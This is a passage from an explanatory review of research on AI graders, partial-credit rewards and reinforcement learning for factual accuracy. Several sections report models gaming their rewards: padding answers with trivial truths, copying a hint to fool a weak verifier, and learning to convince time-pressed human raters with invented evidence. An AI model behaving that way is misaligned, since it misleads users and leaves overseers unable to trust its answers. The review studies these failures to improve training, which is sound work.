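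Giving automated judges the correct answer can remove most of the excess credit. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes judges that accepted wrong physics answers because they looked structurally plausible. When the judges had the correct solution, 85% of these cases disappeared, but cases of too little credit rose from 9 to 12 as the judges began to reject right answers in unexpected forms.

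### Which way judges err

Most of these judges are too lenient, and so are the judges in some broader comparisons. *OSReward* (2026) compares judges of AI agents that use computers. The judges accepted failed work three times as often as they rejected successful work, and even for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success often passed.

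*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) measures leniency towards partly right answers. The researchers wrote short answers to science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten elements. The answers contained 5.45 of these elements on average. A judge marked each element as present or absent and produced usable output for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the elements, and its totals were 0.46 elements too high on average.

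The judge was right on about 95% of the 1,800 elements, but nearly all its errors favoured the answer. It made about 85 mistakes, and its totals were too high by about 83 elements overall, so it must have accepted about 84 elements that were missing and rejected about one that was present.

Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were true but less detailed than the official answer, while human raters accepted them.

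Different judges can also grade the same answers differently. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers provided, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. The paper defines *leniency* as the share of a judge's mistakes that accepted a wrong answer. Changing the model altered this share by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points.

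These differences involve few answers. A judge with average accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so a difference of 56 points affects about 12 of them. But the 3.5% error rate may be too low, because 553 of the 600 labels are verdicts that at least 90% of the judges agreed on. If nearly all of them accepted a wrong answer, it would be labeled correct and their mistakes on it would not be counted.

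### Noticing an error and forgiving it

The physics judges mostly failed to notice errors, since they rejected the answers once they had the solution. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had the correct answer from the start. Giving them less time to reason did not change their leniency, but more detailed instructions reduced it. This suggests that they often noticed that an answer differed from the correct one but disagreed about whether the difference mattered. The evidence is indirect, because detailed instructions can also draw a judge's attention to an error.

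Judges sometimes clearly forgive a wrong answer. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a model had to say which word in a passage of ancient Greek a pronoun referred to. It named the wrong word, but the judge gave it partial credit for trying to explain the context. Sometimes the developer asks for leniency. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users will forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, though their verifier took off a point when an agent wrote "Caron" for "Cardon". In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the prompt tells the grader to accept a response if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, unless the response directly contradicts that answer.

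Often the record doesn't show whether a judge overlooked an error or saw the wording and thought it acceptable. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked people to write answers about pictures and deliberately include one type of error. Three annotators then marked and labeled the errors in each answer. Sometimes they marked nothing, which could mean either. They also confused "invention", something absent from the picture, with "mischaracterization", something present but wrongly described. If annotators can't agree on that label, a rule that penalizes the two differently will be hard to apply even to errors they notice.

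Neither Rosset and colleagues nor Mickus and colleagues compared how people score an answer with one wrong detail and an answer that is mostly invented. An experiment could do this by asking graders to score a correct reference, one with the wrong year and an invented one, then telling them about the errors and asking them to score again. Suppose the reference with the wrong year drops from 9 out of 10 to 7, while the invented one drops from 6 to 1. That would mean graders missed both kinds of error at first, but were much more lenient about the wrong year once they knew.

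### When an error earns the reward for a right answer

In training, a near miss that the grader overlooks earns the same reward as a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the grader misses a share *m* of near misses, and the rule gives the others a score of *s*, a near miss earns

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

on average. The table applies this to possible penalties under the four rules. An abstention scores zero.

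| Score when the grader notices | Grader misses half | Grader misses 90% | Grader misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (lighter penalty) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1 |
| −1 (flat penalty) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −2 (heavier penalty) | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −9 (severe damage) | −4 | 0 | 1 |

If the grader fails to catch 90% of near misses, the first three rules differ by at most 0.15 points, and all three score a near miss higher than "I don't know". If it catches none of them, the choice of rule has no effect.

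Grading errors may also make a flat penalty uneven in practice. If a grader accepts half of all near misses but only 10% of fabrications, and each accepted answer earns 1 while each rejected answer loses 1, a near miss earns 0 on average and a fabrication −0.8. The developer has in effect adopted a lighter penalty for near misses. The penalty for a rejected near miss would have to be 2.6 for the two averages to match.

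The same thing happens when people compare pairs of answers to train a reward model. Suppose that raters who see a correct reference beside one with a swapped number spot the error 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They will prefer the correct reference 60% of the time, and by the standard formula the reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 higher. If they spot an invented paper 90% of the time, they will prefer the correct reference 95% of the time, and the difference in scores will be about 2.9. The reward model then penalizes the invention about seven times as heavily as the swapped number, although nobody chose that ratio. Slightly better polish in the answer with the swapped number might also be enough to offset a difference of 0.4.

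Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only measure their 60% preference more precisely. Forgiven errors are easier to fix, because a developer who disagrees with the graders can change the instructions and have them grade the answers again. With missed errors, the developer doesn't know which answers to send back, but could find out by looking up every number in a few hundred accepted references. If the graders missed nearly all the wrong numbers, raising the penalty will achieve little, and the developer will need to add the lookup to the grading.

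## Whether partial credit helps a model learn to be right

A grader that looks up every number can tell the swapped number from the right one, but the developer still has to decide how to score the swapped number. The case for a lighter penalty assumes that rewarding a model for a close answer helps it learn to give the right answer. That can happen, but the model can also settle on the answer that earns partial credit and stop improving.

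### Two kinds of partial credit

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten factual claims. Nine are true, and the tenth gives the birth year as 1957 instead of 1958. A grader could give the biography 0.9, the fraction of claims that are true. Or it could grade the year by itself and give it some credit for being close.

Only a grader that gives credit for closeness scores near misses and fabrications differently. A grader that counts true claims in effect penalizes every false claim by the same amount, so it would still give the biography 0.9 if the tenth claim had been an invented Nobel Prize.

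The experiments on factual answers described below all give credit for the share of true claims. The effect of a middling score in those experiments also applies to a question whose whole answer is one arXiv number, because the training procedure receives only a score for each answer and responds to a 0.5 in the same way whatever the reason for it. Some other findings, such as the effect on answer length, don't apply because there is little to add to such an answer or leave out.

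### How a common answer can crowd out a right one

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what training does to answers with middling scores. They study a simplified model that has a number for each possible answer, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the model's average reward. If the answers have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

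probability × advantage.

A rare answer therefore becomes more likely only slowly, however good it is. Suppose a model gives the correct Transformer reference 2% of the time (1 point), the reference with a swapped number 60% of the time (0.5 points) and an invented paper 38% of the time (0 points). The average reward is then 0.32.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
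| Correct | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Swapped number | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| Invented paper | 0.38 | −0.32 | −0.122 |

The swapped number's logit rises about eight times as fast as the correct answer's. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the correct answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

The next table shows the same model over 25 rounds of training with a learning rate of 10, so each round adds ten times the current rate to each logit. The last column shows the results when the swapped number gets no credit.

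| Round | Correct, half credit | Swapped number, half credit | Correct, no partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 97% | 58% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 3% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 25 | 57% | 41% | Over 99% |

With half credit, the model takes 25 rounds to answer correctly more than half the time, instead of 5. By round 5, almost every answer is the swapped number, so the average reward is close to 0.5 and the swapped number has an advantage near zero. The correct answer has a large advantage but hardly ever appears.

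How much credit causes this depends on the model. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, *r* the probability of a fabrication and *c* the credit for a near miss, the near miss scores above average when

*c* > *p* / (*p* + *r*).

Here the limit starts at 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, so even a tenth of a point would make the swapped number more common. For a model with *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.86, and half credit would make near misses rarer from the start. The risk that partial credit will make near misses more common is greatest for a model that often comes close but is seldom right, which is also the model that partial credit is supposed to help.

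Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the right answer becomes rarer, but the growth they guarantee is very slow. Without credit for the middling answer, the training time is at most proportional to 1/*p*, and with credit it is at least proportional to 1/*p*^(14/13). Making the right answer a thousand times rarer therefore multiplies the guaranteed ratio between the two training times by about 1.7, although the actual delay may be longer.

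A lighter penalty for near misses can cause the same delay as positive credit, because only the differences between scores matter. In the earlier scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a near miss loses 1 and a fabrication loses 3. This doesn't encourage guessing, but a near miss still scores halfway between a fabrication and a right answer, just as it does with half credit. A flat penalty gives near misses and fabrications the same lowest score, so near misses don't cause the delay. The model can still learn to answer "I don't know" often, since that earns a middling score, much as in the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues observed.

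The analysis also suggests that the choice of penalty hardly matters when a model is already right most of the time. An answer that scores below the model's average generally loses probability, whatever its exact score. Both kinds of error are below average for such a model, so confusing them in the grading should do little damage. Shang and colleagues tried a related idea by measuring how often each of 13 reward models ranked answers correctly, ignoring mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the language model's average. This measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

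### When the near miss resembles the right answer

The example assumes that the three answers have nothing in common, but 1706.03762 and 1706.03726 both begin with 1706.037. A model writes a number piece by piece, so training that makes the swapped number more likely should also make those shared digits more likely.

Shang and colleagues allow for this by adding to each answer's rate the rates of the other answers, multiplied by how much they overlap with it. Suppose the correct and swapped numbers have an overlap of 0.9, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and neither overlaps with the invented paper. With half credit, the correct answer's logit now rises at 0.014 + 0.9 × 0.108, or about 0.11. This table shows how fast the correct answer's probability changes at the start, as a percentage of its current value, with a learning rate of 1:

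| Overlap | Half credit | No partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5% | +2.9% |
| 0.9 | +8.3% | +0.8% |

The ranking has reversed. Without partial credit, the swapped number scores slightly below average, and because of the overlap, this slows the correct number's rise. Shang and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, a model learns to give the right answer reliably only if it gets credit for the middling one. They also find that when training toward one answer works against the other, credit for the middling answer can keep the model from ever reaching the right one.

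Overlap also makes the two answers harder to separate. Under either reward, with an overlap of 0.9, the difference between their logits changes a tenth as fast as it would with no overlap. A model might quickly learn to write 1706.037 and then take a long time to learn the last two digits.

According to the theory, partial credit is most likely to help with near misses, since they resemble the right answer more than other middling answers do. The theory doesn't predict how much two arXiv numbers overlap inside a real model, and the overlap could differ between a swapped digit, a wrong year and a misspelt name.

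### A test with two instructions

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One such pair required the reply to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the reply followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

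The results depended on what the model could do beforehand:

- When it followed both instructions about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well.
- When one instruction was much easier for it, the half-point reward could teach it only the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward taught it both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

Two other small models behaved similarly. But with other pairs of instructions, Qwen quickly learned both under the half-point reward, even though one had started out much easier, and sometimes learned neither under the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers selected pairs that showed representative behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often each outcome would occur.

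The all-or-nothing reward fails because the model learns nothing from a group of sampled answers if all of them are wrong. If the model is right 2% of the time and gives eight answers per group, all eight are wrong in 85% of groups. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 answers per prompt, which would reduce that share to 14%. But at a success rate of 0.1%, all 96 would still be wrong 91% of the time.

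The strongest argument for partial credit is that a model that almost never produces a fully right answer needs some other signal to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which models with almost no initial success did better when training began with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing than when it was all-or-nothing throughout. A developer could do the same with references by giving credit for near misses at first and withdrawing it once right answers appear regularly. The worked example shows that if the answers don't overlap, half credit makes the right answer rarer while it lasts.

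The two instructions are separate parts of a task, so this experiment also tests credit for the parts of an answer that are right. Starting a reply with a verb does not bring it closer to following the alphabet rule. A swapped number probably has more in common with the correct number, so the result is a weaker guide to near misses.

### All-or-nothing rewards for factual answers

The most direct evidence in favour of all-or-nothing grading comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For each training prompt they collected up to ten relevant web pages. A second model then compared the whole answer with passages from those pages, and the reward was

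1 if it found no contradiction, and 0 otherwise.

A *KL penalty* reduced the total as the model's behaviour drifted from that of the original. The main alternative was VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, checks each one against the evidence and returns the share that are correct. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the hallucination rates averaged over two tests each:

| Measure | Before training | Share of correct claims | All-or-nothing |
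|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of general replies) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward did slightly better than the graded reward on long answers and much better on short ones, and it barely changed the general quality of replies. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it reduced false claims in long answers from 66.2% to 37.7%, while the graded reward reduced them to 46.9%.

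The large difference on short answers isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of grading, because the all-or-nothing reward gave "I don't know" a full point for contradicting nothing. After training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 20% to about 18%.

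When Chen, Asai and colleagues required the model to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.2% before training, 20.6% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 19.6% with the graded one. The model learned few new facts with either reward, and its improvement came from leaving out things it didn't know.

Another version of the experiment, which better isolates the effect of grading on a scale, kept the model that looked for contradictions but asked it to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The model in training learned to write in styles that the grader rated highly. However, simply turning VeriScore into a pass or fail score, with a threshold of 0.5, did not prevent a loss of quality. An answer could pass with almost half its claims unsupported, so this was a much weaker test than requiring no errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their result to the combination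 of judging the whole answer and using only two scores.

Because the reward depended on finding contradictions, it may also have been harsher on near misses than on fabrications, without anyone intending it. A wrong year contradicts any page that gives the right one, while an invented prize may contradict nothing. Unsupported claims fell sharply in the final test of long answers, which checked whether evidence supported each claim, so the model didn't simply replace contradicted claims with ones that no page mentioned. But the results don't show how many of the remaining errors were near misses.

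### Padding an answer with easy truths

If the reward is the share of an answer's claims that are true, a model can raise it by adding obvious truths without correcting any errors. An answer with four true claims out of five scores 0.8. Adding 15 obvious truths raises the score to 0.95, although the false claim is still there. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this weakness because it gives both answers 0.

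*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts. If an answer makes *T* claims and evidence supports *F* of them, the reward is

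*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*.

The first term measures precision, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two terms. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations and averaged the results over six tests:

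| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
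| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision gave the highest precision in the table, but unsupported claims still rose from 10.1 to 10.5 per answer. Precision improved only because each answer had eight more true claims, many of them general statements with little relevance to the question. The judge preferred these answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

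The detail term was tiny. Padding an answer from 30 true claims to 38 raises it by only about 0.002, but raises the precision term by about 0.04. Most of the reward for padding therefore came from precision, which is supposed to measure accuracy.

Adding a relevance term largely solved the problem. With precision and relevance together, the model made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and 23% more true ones, and the judge preferred its answers slightly more than half the time. This weakens the case for all-or-nothing grading, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their graded alternative as VeriScore without a relevance term, and it might have lost less quality with one.

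Credit for completeness can encourage a model to add risky claims, rather than the safe but unrequested ones that credit for precision encourages. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, says that the previous version earned points for each checklist item its answer satisfied. Once it had mastered the common items, it added rarer clinical details for small gains, which increased the risk of hallucination.

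The new version also checks individual claims, which introduced a way for near misses to get through. Searching for evidence on thousands of claims is slow, so the system saves its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. If it has already approved 5 mg, it could also approve a later answer of 6 mg. The developers use a separate step to reduce such noise in the reward.

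### Choosing what earns partial credit

A graded reward can work well if it gives accuracy enough weight. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme. They scored each answer on precision *p*, the share of its claims that the evidence supported, and coverage *c*, the share of verified claims in a human operator's reply that the answer also included.

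They first compared rewards based on one or both measures. They counted an answer as a hallucination if a judge found that it made at least one unsupported or distorted claim or broke a response rule.

| Reward | Answers with a hallucination | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 (both equally) | 32.5% | 68.3% |

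Rewarding coverage alone produced agents that addressed what customers wanted and made false statements in three quarters of their answers. F1 was a compromise, but it gives a lot of credit to complete answers that are partly false. The researchers replaced it with

*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*).

An answer that covers all of the operator's points but has support for only half of its claims scores 0.67 under F1 and 0.50 under the new formula. An answer that is entirely supported but covers only 30% of the points scores 0.46 under F1 and 0.51 under the new formula, which puts it just ahead of the first answer. An accurate answer that covers none of the points scores zero under F1 and 0.3 under the new formula.

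With the rest of the reward held fixed, this change reduced the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. The share of responses that met the customer's need rose from 59.1% to 60.5%, and the agent gave text answers slightly less often. Later changes, mainly penalties for specific mistakes that human reviewers found, lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%.

Stoianov and colleagues show that the form of partial credit matters, but both of their formulas give it, so they don't compare partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. Their agent could also look up customer records and company rules. A model that answers from memory can't look up a half-remembered number to correct it, so it may respond differently to the same reward.

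### Shorter and vaguer answers

Critics of all-or-nothing grading can reply that it makes answers short or vague, because every claim that is less than certain reduces the chance of a reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. The model therefore does best to say as little as possible unless something else in training prevents it.

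In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers when the KL penalty's weight was 0.001. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

With a suitable penalty, the model wrote less, but most of what it left out was wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. On AlpacaEval, the answers became shorter, but a judge preferred them about as often as before.

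Vagueness was also a problem for the graded reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore tended to make high-level statements that were trivially true, while the all-or-nothing model gave more specific guidance. They give examples but don't count how often this happened.

The graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the number of true claims from 10.3 to 14.8 on their own set of biographies, an advantage the all-or-nothing reward didn't show. The two studies used different models and counted claims differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that graded credit can lead a model to give more correct information. A developer who wants thorough answers may accept some extra errors in return.

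A reference with only the authors and title is more useful than the same reference with a wrong arXiv number, so leaving out the number can improve an answer. An all-or-nothing reward encourages leaving it out only if the grader accepts an answer without it. If the question requires the number, the model has to guess or abstain.

### An experiment on near misses alone

None of these experiments changes the penalty for near misses while keeping the penalty for fabrications fixed, and then counts how many errors of each kind the model makes. Shang and colleagues vary the credit for following one of two instructions. The studies of factual answers give all false claims the same weight, or give zero to any answer with an error. Stoianov and colleagues define hallucination to include both distorted and unsupported claims, but combine them in a single rate. Pang and colleagues vary the penalty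 only between questions, not between wrong answers to the same question.

A developer could fill this gap with questions about arXiv numbers, since a program can check the answers and measure how close they are. The developer would train several copies of one model on the same questions. Every copy would earn 1 point for a right answer and lose 1 for a fabrication, but a near miss would lose 1 point, half a point or nothing, depending on the copy. The developer would record the shares of right answers, near misses, fabrications and abstentions throughout training, because a count at the end could miss a long delay.

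The copies with lighter penalties should learn the right numbers faster if near misses share enough with the right answers, but if near misses behave like unrelated middling answers, those copies should start giving mostly near misses and learn the right numbers later. The questions would have to include papers that the model has seen in its training text but can't yet cite reliably, because penalizing wrong numbers can't teach it the right number for a paper it has never seen until it happens to guess that number.

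## Whether training makes errors more plausible or rarer

In an experiment like that one, near misses might make up a larger share of the errors after training than before, and the developer would then have to find out why. One possible cause is *selection*, in which training removes crude errors faster than subtle ones, leaving users with fewer errors overall. Another is *persuasion*, in which the model learns to produce more of what its graders accept. Users then get at least as many errors as before, and those errors are harder to catch.

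### Why the share of subtle errors is ambiguous

Suppose a model makes 60 errors in every 100 answers, 40 of them crude and 20 subtle. Training cuts the crude errors to 10 and the subtle ones to 15. Both kinds are now rarer, but subtle errors have risen from a third of all errors to 60%. If a reader catches 90% of crude errors and 30% of subtle ones, the share of errors the reader misses rises from 30% to 46%.

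Persuasion can produce the same percentages. In the last row of this table, the model still makes 60 errors but has replaced some crude ones with subtle ones:

| | Crude errors | Subtle errors | Subtle share | Share the reader misses | Errors missed per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 33% | 30% | 18 |
| After selection | 10 | 15 | 60% | 46% | 11.5 |
| After persuasion | 24 | 36 | 60% | 46% | 27.6 |

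Training can lower the percentage of errors that readers detect through selection, which mostly removes errors that are easy to spot, or through persuasion, which makes errors more convincing. Readers miss fewer errors than before training in the first case and more in the second, even when the detection rates are identical. When Pang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone, people detected 60% of its remaining errors, down from 70%. The model was also right more often, so selection could explain the drop.

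A model can become more persuasive by giving the same wrong answer with a better argument, which lowers the detection rate.

### A test with timed raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for persuasion directly by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after the model was trained. In a reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem (34 on average).

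The rewards imitated human judgement. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests. This resembled what raters did in a pilot, where they checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

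Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
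| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. Each rate is based on roughly 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error for each increase would be about 13 points, and chance is unlikely to explain either one.

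Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, selection could have caused the increase. If training had corrected the answers to questions on which errors are easy to spot, the remaining wrong answers would have been harder to judge even if the model had learned nothing about persuasion.

The comparison is especially well controlled for reading because each question has only one wrong option. When both versions are wrong, they have given the same answer and differ only in their arguments.

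In one case, the trained model's program fooled raters even though it was further from correct than the earlier version's. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find, and the raters rejected it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it was hard to read and passed every test that the raters wrote. A grader who scored the programs by how close they were to correct would have preferred the earlier one.

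The arguments from the reading task also show that a fabrication can become more persuasive without becoming a near miss. Both versions of the model invented evidence for their answers. Raters sometimes found the earlier version's evidence nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version's seemed convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer and cited the statistics in its argument, which Wen and colleagues say the model had made up.

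As a check, they also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human judgement. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### Missing stories and shortened prompts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They looked for the reason and found several problems:

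- The reward models never saw the story. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they had no way to check which option was right.
- The model saw only a short opening piece of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these pieces did not contain enough information to answer the question.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (pieces of text), which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

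In most of the reading task, then, neither the model nor its grader could tell which answer was right, and training could improve little besides how convincing the model's argument was.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

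They then removed and shortened the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story was essential for learning to answer correctly. In their rerun of the original, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that pattern did not return here. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. The older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed.

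The study with human raters was not repeated. The corrected experiment therefore shows only that errors became rarer, falling from 51% of answers to 28%. Because a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time, this drop does not show whether people would have found the remaining errors easier or harder to reject.

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories still have to use them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the paper never mentions these choices. The paper doesn't mention the shortening, but a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is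 not among them.

The defence is weaker for the model's own input than for the reward model's. A hurried rater is a realistic grader, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it has no way to answer. The human raters also had the whole story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

The critics accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they reject using this experiment to estimate how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. They would also be somewhat surprised if the shortened prompts explained most of the programming result.

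The reading experiment is still informative about graders who can't check the answer. A rater who never looks up arXiv numbers is like a reward model that isn't given the story, and training a model on that rater's approval rewards convincing references more than correct ones.

### When imperfect grading does lasting damage

An imperfect grader does not always have this effect. When a grader's mistakes are random, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, training eventually eliminates the wrong answers, and the grader's mistakes mainly slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The paper confirmed this boundary by adding artificial mistakes to the grading of programming tasks.

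*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes only if they are systematic, that is, if they depend on some feature of the answer. The grader that never looks up numbers accepts every correct reference and 43% of the wrong ones, a difference of 57 points. If it accepted wrong references at random, training would eventually favor correct ones. But it accepts every reference with a swapped number and rejects every invented paper, so a reference with a swapped number always gets the same reward as a correct one.

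*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) reports that, in experiments on arithmetic, systematically rejecting some right answers had much the same effect as random grading mistakes, but systematically accepting some wrong ones could make a model stop improving early or get much worse.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such a model gets worse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right answer, the share of right answers is

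*p* × (1 − *q*).

The reward depends only on *p*. Training can therefore raise the reward while right answers become rarer, if *q* rises fast enough.

Whether *q* rises depends on how common the accepted errors already are and what they have in common with right answers. Answers that appear more often have more influence on each update. Learning to avoid rejected answers may also raise the probability of accepted errors more than that of right answers, or the reverse.

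The swapped number illustrates the effect of frequency. Take again the model that gives the right number 10% of the time and the swapped number 30%, with a grader that accepts both. The two answers have the same advantage, but under the rule from Shang and colleagues the swapped number's logit rises three times as fast because it is three times as common. If the answers have nothing else in common, training proceeds like this:

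| Accepted answers | Right number | Swapped number |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 73% | 10% | 62% |
| 95% | 4% | 91% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% |

When each round doubled the weight of every accepted answer, the ratio of the wrong number to the right one stayed at three to one. Here it reaches about fifty to one. If the right number had been more common at the start, it would have become the dominant answer instead.

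Moya and colleagues produced a similar result in a small language model. The model had to replace a row of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

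The researchers had prepared the model with a mixture of examples, 30% of which copied the hint. The experiment therefore shows how completely a model can come to rely on a shortcut it has already seen, not how often it would find one on its own.

They also prove that the problem can't, in general, be detected from the training record, which contains answers, rewards and the model's own probabilities and would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Someone has to check accepted answers in another way. When the researchers checked a random quarter of them and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely, 95.2% of answers on new prompts were correct. Checking all accepted answers raised this only to 97.2%. For references, a developer might get most of the benefit by looking up one accepted number in four.

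### Training on leaky tests

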